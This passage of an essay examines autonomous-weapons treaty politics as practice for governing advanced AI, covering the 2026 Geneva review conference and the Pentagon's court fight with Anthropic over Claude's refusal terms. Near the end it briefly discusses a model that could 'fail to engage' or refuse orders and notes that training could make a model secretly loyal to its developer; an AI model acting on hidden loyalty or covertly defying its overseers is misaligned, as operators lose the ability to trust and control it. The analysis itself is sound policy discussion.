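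Inspection may be one of the areas where limiting autonomous weapons gives states the least practice for limiting advanced AI. A reader worried that states could develop autonomous weapons in secret more easily than nuclear or chemical ones, and so would not trust each other. An army can make a piloted drone autonomous by changing its software, which no inspector can see from the outside. Training the most advanced AI, by contrast, takes enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could learn to count those without any experience of inspecting drones.

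Bogosian also disagreed that the weapons were an easy place to begin coordinating, because defence companies might lobby for them and appeals to national security are powerful. He thought it would be easier to coordinate on civilian AI, supercomputers or internet connections. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cares about a treaty on internet connections, so reaching one would prove little. He said the point of an agreement on weapons was to show that armies could agree about something important to them.

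Events have mostly supported Bogosian on this question. He conceded that AI weapons looked relatively easy to regulate at the time, but predicted that they would become harder to regulate the more useful they became in battle. They have since become very useful in Ukraine, and a large industry now makes them.

### Whether restraint would weaken democracies

Campaigns against autonomous weapons take place mainly in the United States and other liberal democracies. Bogosian feared that stigmatizing the weapons there before any treaty existed would amount to giving them up unilaterally. He accepted that a country should renounce some weapons whatever others do, but he thought other weapons justify a treaty and should not be given up while an enemy still has them. He added that a country must be willing to build a weapon if it wants to use the threat of building it to get an opponent to negotiate.

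Aguirre found this argument strange, because a country can hardly agree with others to give something up unless it is willing in principle to do so. He called it a straw man to suggest that campaigners wanted democracies to disarm while their enemies did not, since a multilateral treaty binds everyone who joins it. He also thought such a treaty would serve American security, because cheap weapons that anyone can copy threaten the advantage the strongest armies have gained from decades of spending.

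There is little sign so far that shame has held back the United States, which has resisted a binding treaty and is expanding its autonomous forces. Bogosian's worry may still apply to smaller democracies. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

### Goodwill as a limited resource

The same reader who doubted the man with the "confirm" button expected that a treaty on autonomous weapons would improve neither the military use of AI nor the development of AGI. He worried that it might use up the goodwill that countries and companies would need for a more important agreement later. He also thought it quite likely that the first powerful AGI would come from an attempt to do science or make money, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool.

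Aguirre doubted that goodwill runs out in this way. He expected each agreement to create habits and procedures that make the next one easier, though he allowed that governments might have limited political capital. He would choose a sensible treaty on powerful AI over a weapons treaty if he could have only one. He accepted that work on weapons would be less relevant if AGI came from private companies, but thought it wise to prepare for more than one possibility.

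One can put the two views into the same formula. Let a be the amount by which a weapons treaty would itself reduce the risk of a bad transition, b the reduction from an AGI agreement, and Δ the change that the weapons treaty makes in the chance of getting the AGI agreement. The total benefit of the weapons treaty is

a + Δ × b

Aguirre thinks Δ is positive, and his critic thinks it is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 percentage point and b is 5. The weapons treaty then does net harm only if it lowers the chance of an AGI agreement by more than 20 percentage points, which seems a lot for one unrelated treaty. If a is only 0.1 percentage points, the treaty does net harm if it lowers that chance by more than 2 points. Losing goodwill is therefore a reasonable worry for someone who thinks the weapons themselves hardly matter, but people who fear robot-backed coups can mostly ignore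 it.

Nobody has evidence about the size of Δ, or even whether it is above zero. The precedent argument is a reasonable additional motive for a treaty, but it is too speculative to be the main one.

### Treaty talks in late 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Their expert group had already agreed on possible elements of a set of rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked the conference to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

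The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and finally refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible.

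Any decision needs the consent of all 128 parties, so a single country can block it (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). More than 100 states wanted new law. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, lists China, Iran, Ukraine and European states in general among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. However, it also lists Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

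Accounts also differ about the United States. Løvold's headline blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had acted in bad faith but the Americans had looked for a compromise. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Americans had proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this, saying that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

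A majority could go around the convention. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that 163 states used it to call for negotiations on an instrument. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but its resolutions aren't binding. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the convention's consensus process and concluded their own treaty in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

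A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still discourage exports and make it harder for smaller states to buy swarms. It would do little to prevent a war between great powers or a coup inside one of them, because those countries would not be members. An understanding between the United States and China would probably matter more for those dangers than a hundred other states signing the treaty. The Americans told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, though they made no binding commitment.

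Talks on limiting autonomous weapons are in their fourteenth year, and armies have changed faster than the texts being negotiated. If these talks are a rehearsal for governing AGI, they have gone badly so far. An AGI agreement that needed every country's consent might well not be reached until after AGI was built.

### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review some systems before development and use. In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI. Suppliers would have no say over lawful uses, including in autonomous weapons.

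Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's model Claude was a supply chain risk, and his department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

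Hegseth based Anthropic's supply chain designation on two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also did not think the law in her case, which requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary, covered a supplier openly enforcing its contract.

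On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also disagreed with Lin about retaliation, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

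The California court's injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

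Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that it had agreed to drop all other restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts also exclude directing autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. If so, the department has accepted similar limits from another supplier, and the dispute may have been as much about who enforces the limits as about what they forbid.

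The "fail to engage" argument poses a problem for anyone worried about coups. A commander in a legitimate battle needs weapons that fire on command, but a model that refuses orders is one of the few things that could stop a leader who has replaced his soldiers with machines. The ability that worried the judges is real, because similar training could make a model secretly loyal to its developer. However, excluding the company that announced its restrictions doesn't help identify a supplier that hides them.

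Even if Anthropic wins, its terms will apply only to its own models. The Pentagon could buy a model from a company with no such rule, or use an open-weight model with no supplier to object. The prohibition on mass surveillance might do more to prevent a coup than the one on autonomous weapons, since a leader who can identify disloyal officers may not need such weapons. Legislation could bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI but has not said which uses Congress should restrict.
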